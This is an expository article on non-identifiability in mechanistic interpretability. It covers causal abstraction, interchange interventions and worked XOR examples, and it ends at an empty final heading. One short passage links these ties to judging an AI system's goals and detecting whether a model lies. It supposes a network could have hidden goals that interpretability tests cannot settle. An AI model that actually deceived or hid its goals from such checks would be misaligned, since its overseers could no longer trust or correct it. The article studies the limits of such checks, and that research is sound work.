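# Epistemic and metaphysical readings of non-identifiability in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

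## What does it mean that a network has several valid mechanistic explanations?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover this method, usually as a short algorithm that a person can follow, and has its own tests for proposed explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers habitually write of "the circuit" behind a behaviour, as though only one explanation could pass these tests, and shows that for very small networks many incompatible explanations pass. This is an example of non-identifiability, which means that more than one incompatible explanation meets a stated standard of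 evidence. It is open to dispute whether the evidence is too thin to single out the right explanation or whether there is no single right explanation to find.

### A network as a causal system

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that determines its value from the values of others. In an intervention, a researcher overrides some of these rules by setting some internal activations to chosen values, then lets the rest of the network run.

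*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network. The network takes two pairs of binary inputs and reports whether the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. Two neurons in the first layer compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 if the first two inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. Two other neurons do the same for the second pair. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the answer is yes. Setting the first neuron to 1 makes the later layers respond as they would if the first pair differed, so the answer changes to no.

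The toy network already has a mechanistic explanation, which consists of an algorithm and an alignment map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two verdicts. The map translates activations into those verdicts, so "the first pair matches" is true exactly when the first two neurons have equal activations. Without the map, the algorithm would only be one possible way of doing the task. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that philosophers of science use a looser definition: a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon.

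Work on larger networks often starts by finding a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to the smallest part that could still do a simple task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar quality. Deleting only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the network, badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient. Finding a circuit shows which parts produce a behaviour, but further work is needed to establish what those parts compute.

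### Testing an explanation

The standard test of a map is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state with the state the network has on a different input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations at that location. They then run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations there with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so an output of 12 supports it. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, while 15 would suggest that the location held the sum of all three digits.

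One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For example, three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the outputs match on 900,000 of those pairs, the IIA is 0.9. When there are too many pairs to test, researchers use a random sample.

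In the adder, matches on every pair for every stored value would establish causal abstraction, the relation between a network and a simpler algorithm when interventions on one match interventions on the other. Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network, ω(i) its counterpart on the algorithm, and τ the alignment map. Applying i to L and mapping the result through τ must give the same output as applying ω(i) to H. An explanation can have perfect IIA without meeting this condition. As Méloux and colleagues note, the full relation also requires an account of the components that an explanation leaves out.

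In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method beyond arithmetic, to a hard test of logical inference between English sentences. A network built from the language model BERT scored 88% on the test, and a simpler baseline scored 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly realised the tree-shaped logic that generates the correct labels, but revealed no such structure in the baseline.

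### Identifiability, in statistics and here

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would reveal the true values. The model y = a·b·x is not identifiable. Unlimited measurements of x and y would determine the product ab but not a and b separately, because a = 2, b = 3 fits exactly as well as a = 1, b = 6.

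Similarly, a network's function does not uniquely determine its weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes to the weights that leave the function the same. One reorders the neurons within a layer, along with their connections. The other multiplies a neuron's outgoing weights by a positive number and divides its incoming weights by the same number. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that most ReLU networks have weight settings that the function determines up to these two changes, if exceptional settings are excluded from the comparison.

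That work concerns whether a network's weights can be determined from its function. Méloux and colleagues apply the term "identifiability" to explanations instead. They take the weights as given and ask whether a fixed standard of validity admits exactly one explanation. The answer depends on the standard, since two explanations may reproduce the outputs equally well but differ in IIA.

They also had to define incompatibility, because many explanations can coexist. An account of what a program is for, for example, is compatible with an account of its steps. On their definition, two explanations conflict if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For instance, two different algorithms can compute exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs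 is true. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second is false. The other computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", then checks that one of them is true. The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate variables, so a claim to have located the first in a network's activations conflicts with a claim to have located the second.

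### Two networks, or two explanations of one network

The puzzle of non-identifiability arises mainly when a single network has two valid explanations. This is easy to confuse with the case where two networks behave alike but compute differently.

The best-known pair of networks comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained small networks on modular addition, or addition on a clock face with 59 hours instead of 12. The two main types of network both arrange the numbers around a circle. "Clock" networks add angles, just as moving a clock hand three hours on from ten brings it to one. "Pizza" networks take the midpoint between the two numbers and work out which slice of the disc it falls in. This works less well for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. In a pizza network, the score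 for the right answer therefore includes an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the inputs and w sets their spacing on the circle. The clock method does not have this factor, so researchers can tell the two types apart by measurement.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks with identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay, one with feedback loops and one without. No amount of input–output data from that delay can distinguish them, but recordings from a single interior unit do so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also trained 30 networks to track whether a running count was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, although the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These are different networks, so each can have its own correct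 explanation without contradiction.

Researchers have disagreed about how small networks multiply permutations. A permutation reorders a list, and multiplying two means applying one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks treat permutations as matrices and compose them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up but concluded that the networks sort permutations into cosets, families such as "every reordering that puts item 5 first", and combine memberships until one answer remains. They supported this with causal experiments, but still needed extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations had diverged.

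Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves. To check this explanation, they turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. For 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five items, the guarantee was 95% or better, and the program ran three times faster than a check of every input. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. The two earlier accounts were tied in large part because both were incomplete, and the fuller account partly incorporates both.

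Other ties between explanations may not be resolved as satisfactorily, and they also occur outside toy tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes alternative circuits in pre-trained language models from three families.

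Whether two networks perform the same computation depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks carry out one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders: the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct sum. On this view, clock and pizza networks differ roughly the way two implementations of one search procedure do when they store data in different structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers the related hypothesis that the architectures reach the same geometric map through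 different intermediate representations. Whether the computations are the same has no answer until someone decides how much detail counts, so the definition of incompatible explanations holds the manner of simplification constant.

### No missing parts

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read every activation, set it to any value and repeat the experiment exactly. Rival explanations of a network therefore can't disagree about something unobservable, as rival theories in other sciences often do when they posit, for example, a particle that no detector has yet picked up. Geiger and colleagues (2023) remark that a network's low-level causal workings are, in one sense, already fully known, unlike those of weather, brains and economies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher's position to that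 of a physicist who could see and move every atom. But this access does not guarantee understanding. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine brain science with unlimited power to record and stimulate, and cite many authors who hold that good explanations of thought would still be far off, because such explanations belong at a higher level than the cells.

When two explanations of a network fit the evidence equally well, researchers may still not know what the network's parts would do under untested conditions, even though they know the parts themselves. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. A study by He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on one task. Testing all 144 heads this way would involve a number of subsets 44 digits long.

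### Goals, and two readings of a tie

Claims about what an AI system wants are high-level descriptions of this sort. Suppose a network steers a video-game character towards a coin that always lies at the right-hand edge of the level. On a mechanistic view, saying that the network wants the coin means that some internal state represents the coin's position and drives the choice of moves. Saying that it wants to reach the right-hand edge puts a different variable in that role. No single weight is a goal, and a list of the weights does not show which description fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a network's high-level properties supervene on the low-level facts, which means that two networks could not differ in their high-level properties without also differing in the low-level facts. That leaves open how to get from one level to the other. Detecting deception raises the same difficulty.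 Williams and colleagues ask whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires, and how anyone could identify them. If several explanations of a network pass every accepted test but assign it different goals, those tests do not settle which goals it has.

On the epistemic reading, a tie is a case of underdetermination: the evidence does not settle which explanation is true, though one of them may be, and more interventions or unusual inputs would separate the rivals. The metaphysical reading starts from rivals that are interventionally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same result for every possible intervention, including those not yet tried. Its defenders may conclude that the case is indeterminate, with no fact that makes one description right and the others wrong, or that the rivals are notational variants, descriptions that translate into each other without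 gain or loss of content. The toy network with two pairs of inputs suggests how the rivals could be notational variants. One description uses the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", while another keeps the first variable and replaces the second with "the pairs are alike" (both match or neither does). Anyone who knows the values in one description can calculate the values in the other, and Geiger and colleagues show how to translate the interventions as well.

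## How does missing evidence differ from agreement on every intervention?

Two incompatible explanations of a network can both predict the result of every test run so far. This tie is epistemic if some possible test that hasn't been run would give a result that only one of them predicts. It is residual if no possible test would, in which case the explanations are interventionally equivalent. Calling a tie residual leaves open whether the explanations are notational variants or whether there is no fact about which is right.

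A single test that breaks a tie proves that the tie was epistemic. Proving that a tie is residual takes an argument that covers every possible test, so a tie that remains after a thousand tests may still be epistemic.

### Three rival explanations of XOR

Suppose a network computes exclusive-or (XOR) with two internal units and an output gate. Unit h1 computes OR, so it is 1 if at least one input is 1. Unit h2 computes NAND, so it is 1 unless both inputs are 1. According to rival A, the gate is AND, which gives 1 only if h1 and h2 are both 1. According to rival B, the gate is XNOR, which gives 1 whenever h1 and h2 are equal. Rival C keeps h1 but replaces h2 with its negation, g, which is 1 when h2 is 0, and describes the gate as "h1 and not g".

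| h1 | h2 | Inputs that produce this pair | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 01 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three rival explanations give the correct output for all four inputs. A and B differ only when h1 and h2 are both 0, which never happens in normal use, because h1 is 0 only on input 00 and h2 is 0 only on input 11. An interchange intervention can produce this combination by running the network on 00, where h1 is 0, and replacing h2 with its value on 11, which is also 0. A predicts an output of 0 and B predicts 1, so the result refutes one of them.

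This test is easy to miss. There are 32 ways to swap one unit's value: four inputs to run, four to copy from, and two units. Only two of them produce the missing pair, the one above and its mirror image, which runs 11 and copies h1 from 00. If the gate is in fact AND, B still predicts the other 30 correctly and has an IIA of about 0.94. A researcher who tried ten swaps at random would miss both slightly more than half the time. Copying both units from the same input can't produce the missing pair, because it only reproduces a pair that already occurs.

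The tie between A and C, by contrast, is residual, because the table covers every combination of the two units and A and C agree on every row. For example, the swap that sets h2 to 0 also sets g to 1, so "h1 and not g" gives 0, just as AND does. This agreement doesn't settle whether C merely rewords A, which depends on what it takes for two explanations to have the same content.

### Which tests, and which rivals

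A verdict of "tied" depends on which questions researchers ask and which explanations they admit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, makes both choices explicit. It defines an interpretability task by a distribution μ over questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The average error of an explanation e is

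$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here 𝔠 is the network together with its distribution of inputs, q(𝔠) is the true answer to question q, and S_e(q) is the answer that follows from e. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error, apart from symmetries that researchers have agreed to ignore. IIA equals 1 − L when every interchange intervention is equally likely and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

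If the questions cover only the four inputs of the XOR network, A, B and C all have an error of zero. If they cover the 32 swaps and the gate is AND, B's error rises to 1/16 while A and C stay at zero. The task is then identifiable only if researchers have agreed in advance to ignore a change of name such as h2 to g. Identifiability therefore depends on both the task and the system. *The Dead Salmons* also points out that, as long as some admissible explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can enlarge the set of tied explanations but never shrink it. A residual tie is one that remains when the questions include every possible test.

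Researchers can also break a tie by considering fewer explanations. Suppose they assume that the output gate is a single threshold neuron, which fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. No such neuron can compute XNOR, so this assumption rules out B without an experiment. The assumption may be true, and anyone with the weights could check it, but unless someone does, B is excluded only by assumption. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report such restrictions as assumptions rather than findings.

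### How much evidence separates two mechanisms

One swap is enough for the XOR network because it is deterministic and tiny. In other cases the results vary from trial to trial, either because the units are noisy or because there are too many prompts to run and researchers have to sample them. He et al. calculate what such experiments can establish and how many trials they need.

Their theory describes a mechanism, θ, by the probabilities with which the network moves from one state to the next. A claim about the mechanism has the form F(θ) > c, where F is a quantity calculated from those probabilities and c is a threshold. The experimenter has a list of permitted actions. Each action sets some units, lets the network run and records certain units afterwards. The information distance D* measures how well these actions can separate the true mechanism from the mechanisms that would make the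 claim false:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta' \in \overline{\mathcal{H}_c}}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

The weight w_a is the share of trials spent on action a, and P^a_θ is the distribution of results that θ gives under that action. The KL term is the average evidence from one trial for θ over a falsifying mechanism θ′, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. For each way of dividing up the trials, the formula finds the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from θ, then selects the division that makes this worst case easiest to distinguish. The bar over 𝓗_c means that the falsifying set includes mechanisms on its boundary.

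The main theorem is about certificates, which are rules for asserting a claim with a probability of error of at most α, however long the experiment runs. If D* is zero, no certificate has more than a probability α of asserting the claim, even if the claim is true and the sample is enormous. If D* is above zero, some certificate is sure to assert the claim eventually. Any certificate with that property needs at least

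$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. He and colleagues also give a procedure that approaches this minimum as α shrinks, without knowing the mechanism beforehand. The proof assumes that there are finitely many actions and results, that every result has some chance of occurring under every mechanism, and that the probabilities change continuously from one mechanism to another.

Suppose that the final output of the XOR network flips on 10% of runs, the gate is AND, and B is the only alternative. If the experimenter can only choose inputs, A and B predict the same probabilities, so D* is zero and no number of runs can distinguish them. If the experimenter can also perform the decisive swap, A predicts an output of 1 on 10% of runs and B predicts it on 90%. Each trial supplies 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 units of evidence on average. For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a minimum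 of ln 20 / 1.76, or about 1.7 trials.

The number of interventions needed to test a claim rises steeply as the true success rate approaches the claimed threshold. The paper claims that in small recurrent networks, some set of at most three units carries the answer on more than 90% of swaps. If the best set succeeds on 94% of swaps, the test needs at least 293 interventions at the 5% error level. The minimum is about 1,260 at 92% and about 5,230 at 91%, so halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. The same calculation applies to the language model circuits that the paper later audits.

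A tie is not necessarily residual when D* is zero, because D* depends on which actions are permitted. For the noisy XOR network, adding one swap to the permitted actions raised D* from 0 to 1.76. The tie between A and C falls outside the theory because both explanations assign the network the same transition probabilities, so no quantity calculated from those probabilities can favour one over the other.

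### Two ties that one more measurement breaks

He and colleagues illustrate the case of zero information with the pair of networks that behave alike, one with feedback and one without. The match can be calculated from the noise in the network with feedback. Each of its four units computes whether an odd number of the other three were on, and the units are right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. A unit that is right with probability p has fidelity 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect unit. The experimenter sets the first unit (the input) and reads it again two steps later (the output). The starting states of the other units each enter the calculation twice and cancel out, which leaves the input and the noise of all four units. The fidelities multiply to 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155, so the output matches the input on (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%, of runs.

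The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it and succeeds with probability 0.697, a fidelity of 0.394. Two copies have a fidelity of 0.394² ≈ 0.155, which gives the same 57.8%. But the networks differ in integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole that one theory identifies with consciousness. It is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and 0 in the chain. The tie is epistemic because the networks behave differently after one step or three, and recording an interior unit would also distinguish them. The paper proves that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart of this kind for any delay the experimenter chooses.

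Recordings from inside a network can also leave some of its properties undetermined. Suppose researchers know the starting state of a five-unit parity network but can record only three units. The two hidden units affect the others only through their combined parity, so an error in one has the same effect on the recordings as an error in the other. However long they record, researchers can determine only the product of the hidden units' fidelities, just as measurements of x and y in y = a·b·x determine only ab. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, because both pairs multiply to 0.32. The calculated distributions differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

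Researchers can tell the two cases apart by setting one hidden unit once. The probability of some recorded outcome then differs between the cases by up to 0.018 or 0.011, depending on which unit is set. Differences this small take many trials to detect, but without the intervention no number of trials would be enough. The same paper also considers a related network in which one of four units goes unrecorded and researchers look only one step ahead. Any valid 95% interval for integrated information must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however large the sample, while the largest possible value for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits.

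### Tests that nobody can afford

An epistemic tie requires that some possible test would separate the explanations, even if that test is impractical to find. Suppose two explanations of a network with 100 binary inputs agree on every combination of inputs except one, and nobody knows which. Trying every combination at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The tie is still epistemic, because one of those runs would separate the two explanations.

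A test can also be impractical because its results hardly differ. He and colleagues describe two mechanisms whose probabilities are so close that their software treats them as equal. The mechanisms' integrated information still differs greatly, because this quantity can jump at a tie. An experimenter would need to observe more than 9.66 × 10²³ transitions to estimate it to within 0.2 bits with 95% reliability.

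Results in complexity theory suggest that, even with access to the weights, researchers have no general shortcut for calculating the answer without trying every case. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that a formal version of the problem of interpreting a classifier's decisions is complete for the class NP^PP. For problems this hard, even checking a proposed answer can require a count over exponentially many cases. The paper also shows that no reasonable approximation method for a version of the problem runs in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

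Researchers might also restrict their questions to realistic inputs, but this does not make the general problem easier. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain* that many explanation problems stay in the same complexity class when restricted to inputs from a given distribution, if either the model or the filter that recognises those inputs is a standard neural network.

These theorems are about the hardest cases and about explanations of individual decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about rival mechanisms. A particular pair of rivals may be easy to separate, as A and B are. Researchers can also sometimes replace a long list of tests with formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every case in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies this approach to circuits.

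### Agreement on interventions, disagreement on counterfactuals

Causal theorists distinguish three levels of question. Observational questions are about which things occur together. Interventional questions are about what happens, in general, if someone sets a variable. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in one particular case if a variable had been different. Two models can match on every observation and every intervention but differ on counterfactuals.

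For example, suppose that a patient's recovery depends on a hidden coin toss. In one model, patients recover if the coin lands heads, and the drug does nothing. In the other, untreated patients recover on heads and treated patients recover on tails. Both models predict that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients will recover, so a randomised trial of any size cannot distinguish them. But they disagree about whether an untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered with the drug. In the first model the patient would have, and in the second the patient would not. Nobody can test this, because it would require treating the same patient with the same coin toss. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) cites earlier work that traces the difficulty of falsifying counterfactual predictions to this kind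 of non-identifiability.

Suppose that an input bit in a deterministic network takes the place of the coin and an internal unit takes the place of the drug. The two models predict the same average output over random inputs, whatever value the researcher gives the unit, so comparing averages cannot distinguish them. But if the researcher runs one input twice and changes only the unit, the first model predicts the same output both times, while the second predicts that it will flip. This is an ordinary experiment on a network, although nobody can do the equivalent with a patient. Interchange interventions work in this way, since they keep the input fixed and show what the output would have been if one internal state had been different.

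The method works only if researchers control all the randomness. If a simulated network has noisy units, they need to save the random numbers and reuse them. In a physical system whose noise nobody can reproduce, the two models would still match on every possible test, yet they imply different answers to a meaningful question. Some models that no test can separate may therefore differ in more than notation.

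### What counts as the same intervention

Saying that two explanations agree on every intervention assumes that both are about the same interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues show how easily this assumption fails. In an imagined dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an action as the right intervention only when the results match her prediction, so no result could prove her wrong.

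The paper proves that this circularity is hard to avoid. Four rules for matching actions to interventions all look reasonable:

- An action that produces the results predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
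- An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count as an intervention.

Anyone who adopts all four rules has to accept every causal model that fits the passive observations. To make a model falsifiable, researchers must give up at least one rule, for example by treating any action that fixes a variable as an intervention on that variable alone.

The difficulty is greatest for high-level variables, because there are many ways to change them. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. In the paper's simplified example, one extra unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2, while one extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model that contains only total cholesterol predicts a rise of 0.5 for each extra unit. Whether an experiment refutes this model depends on which ways of raising total cholesterol qualify as the intervention.

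Explanations of neural networks also use high-level variables, but the low-level interventions behind them are better defined. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction usually starts a regress, since an even lower-level model would be needed to define what counts as an intervention on the low-level one. They consider artificial networks an exception. A network literally runs as a causal model, so it seems clear what it means to set a neuron's activation.

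Researchers can therefore compare A and C by what they predict when someone sets particular neurons to particular values. Matching interventions by variable name instead would produce a false disagreement. Suppose that h1 is 1 and someone sets "the second variable" to 1. A predicts an output of 1 and C predicts 0, but only because this means setting h2 to 1 under A and to 0 under C.

Explanations with less similar maps are harder to compare. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which one model has a single variable with four values and another represents the same value as two binary digits. The two-digit model predicts that setting the second digit to 0 leaves the first evenly split between 0 and 1. But setting the four-valued variable to 1 makes both digits 0. The two-digit model is therefore wrong if every action that makes the second digit 0 counts as an intervention on that digit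 alone, but right if this action counts as setting both digits. Yet the two-digit model loses no information and satisfies a strict published definition of abstraction.

Defenders of rival maps could use this freedom to dismiss any awkward result as an improper intervention, as Sofia does. To prevent this, researchers can list the neuron settings before the experiment and work out what each explanation predicts for each. Some explanations will make no prediction for some settings. For instance, A and C cover only the values 0 and 1, so neither predicts what happens when h2 is 0.5. If a defender of A adds that the gate fires when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5, A makes a prediction that C does not. A defender of C can restore the tie by adding that the gate fires when h1 − g exceeds 0.5, where g is now 1 − h2.

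## What have exhaustive searches of small networks found?

A network with only a few neurons has so few possible circuits that a computer can check all of them. Méloux and colleagues did this for small networks trained on logic functions such as XOR. In one XOR network, they found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to locate just two algorithms in the network. The two searches used different standards of evidence, and further interventions would distinguish between many of the explanations that did equally well in them.

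### Two ways to search

A typical network in these experiments has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep. In the circuit-first search, a circuit qualifies if it gives the right answers when run alone. The researchers then interpret the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate and a threshold. Activations above the threshold count as 1 and those below it count as 0. The interpretation is valid if, in ordinary runs on all four input combinations, each neuron has the value that its gate would produce from the values feeding into it.

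The algorithm-first search starts with logical formulas for XOR and looks for neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. An alignment must have perfect IIA to count. The four inputs give only 16 ordered pairs to test for each variable, so the researchers can try every interchange intervention on one variable at a time. They count only minimal alignment maps, which use no more neurons than they need.

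### Why one circuit has so many interpretations

Méloux and colleagues list some detailed results for another XOR network, which had 59 error-free circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of these circuits has 24 interpretations and contains two neurons from the first hidden layer, here called p and q, and two from the second, r and s. Two of the interpretations assign the same gates to all four neurons: p is NAND, q is NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), r is "if p then q" (0 only if p is 1 and q is 0), and s is "p or q". They differ in the output gate, which is "not r" in one and "s and not r" in the other.

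| Input | p | q | r | s | "not r" | "s and not r" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Like AND and XNOR in the hand-worked example, the two interpretations differ only on a combination of values that never occurs in an ordinary run. Here, that combination is r = 0 and s = 0. Running the circuit on input 11 with r replaced by its value from input 01 produces this combination, so the tie between the interpretations is epistemic.

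Missing combinations also help explain why the counts are so large. Ordinary runs determine a gate's output only for the combinations of values that occur. For each missing combination, the gate could output either 0 or 1, which doubles the number of possible gates. For example, if the researchers set a higher dividing line for s, then r and s always have opposite values. Two combinations are now missing, so four output gates fit, and all four appear in the published list. The numbers of choices at different neurons multiply, so a slightly larger circuit can easily have hundreds of interpretations.

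The choice of dividing line adds more interpretations. The activation of p is highest on 00, lower on 01 and 10, and lowest on 11. A line at −0.003 makes p NAND, while a line at 0.321 makes it NOR. The same is true of q with different lines, so the 24 interpretations form 12 pairs that differ only in which neuron is NAND and which is NOR. To separate them, a researcher can run the circuit on 01 but replace p's activation with the one it has on 00. If p is NAND, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If p is NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 0. Either result rules out 12 of the 24 interpretations.

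Researchers can separate some tied interpretations only by recording more than the output. Two of the interpretations both give the output as "not r", but s is "p or q" in one and a copy of p in the other. Because s doesn't affect the output in either, swaps can separate them only if researchers record s itself. If they run the circuit on 11 and replace q with its value from a run on 00, s should be 1 if it is "p or q" and 0 if it copies p.

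Other interpretations do not really conflict. The activation of s is above 0.777 on every input except 11, and above 0.987 only on 01 and 10. Two interpretations that apply different thresholds to s may both be right, because a single activation can carry more information than one binary variable.

Interventions might also eliminate many of the first network's 45,500 interpretations, which met the same standard, and many of its 85 circuits, which only had to give the right outputs. The number of circuits may overstate the disagreement, because some may be larger versions of others. When the researchers counted the 59 circuits, they did not require a circuit to leave out any of the network, so even the complete network qualifies as a circuit.

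### Explanations that pass every single swap

Ties at perfect IIA are harder to break, since researchers have already tried every swap of one variable. For the network with 59 circuits, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found valid maps for four of them, 12 maps in all. Two of the four formulas are

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

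where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula on the left uses the variables NAND and OR, and the one on the right uses their negations, AND and NOR. Their maps use the same neurons, so this tie is residual, as it was when rival C replaced one of rival A's variables with its negation. Méloux and colleagues count it as a tie between two algorithms because they treat formulas as the same only if they differ in the order of their terms.

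Other maps place the same formula in different neurons. The NAND-and-OR formula has two valid maps. Both place NAND in q, but one places OR in p and the other in t, the remaining neuron of the first hidden layer. If both maps have perfect IIA, both must fail when researchers swap two variables at once.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 00 and copies q and t from 01. NAND and OR are both 1 on 01, so the map with OR in t predicts an output of 1. The first layer now has p from 00 and q and t from 01, which is the same state produced by running the network on 01 and copying only p from 00. For that single swap, the map with OR in p predicts 0, and since this map has perfect IIA, the network's output must be 0. The map with OR in t is therefore wrong about the double swap. The same argument with p and t exchanged refutes the map with OR in p.

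Both maps can pass every single-variable swap only because q is not a pure NAND. Its activation is higher on 00 than on 01, although NAND is 1 on both, and the later layers respond to the difference. Perfect IIA for each variable separately is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even when researchers have tested every pair of inputs.

However, two maps can place the same variable in different locations without conflicting. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes OR, a neuron in the second layer copies it, and the rest of the network uses only the copy. Swapping either neuron's value has the same effect on the output. A map that places OR in the first neuron and a map that places it in the second are both right, because the value passes through both neurons.

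Under the definition of incompatible explanations used by Méloux and colleagues, these two maps are rivals. They assume that a variable has only one correct location and, when counting algorithms, that differently worded formulas are different algorithms. The 159 maps in the first network involve only two algorithms, so most of the ties among them are about location. Some of these may be harmless copies, while others may fail under double swaps.

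### What changes the number of explanations

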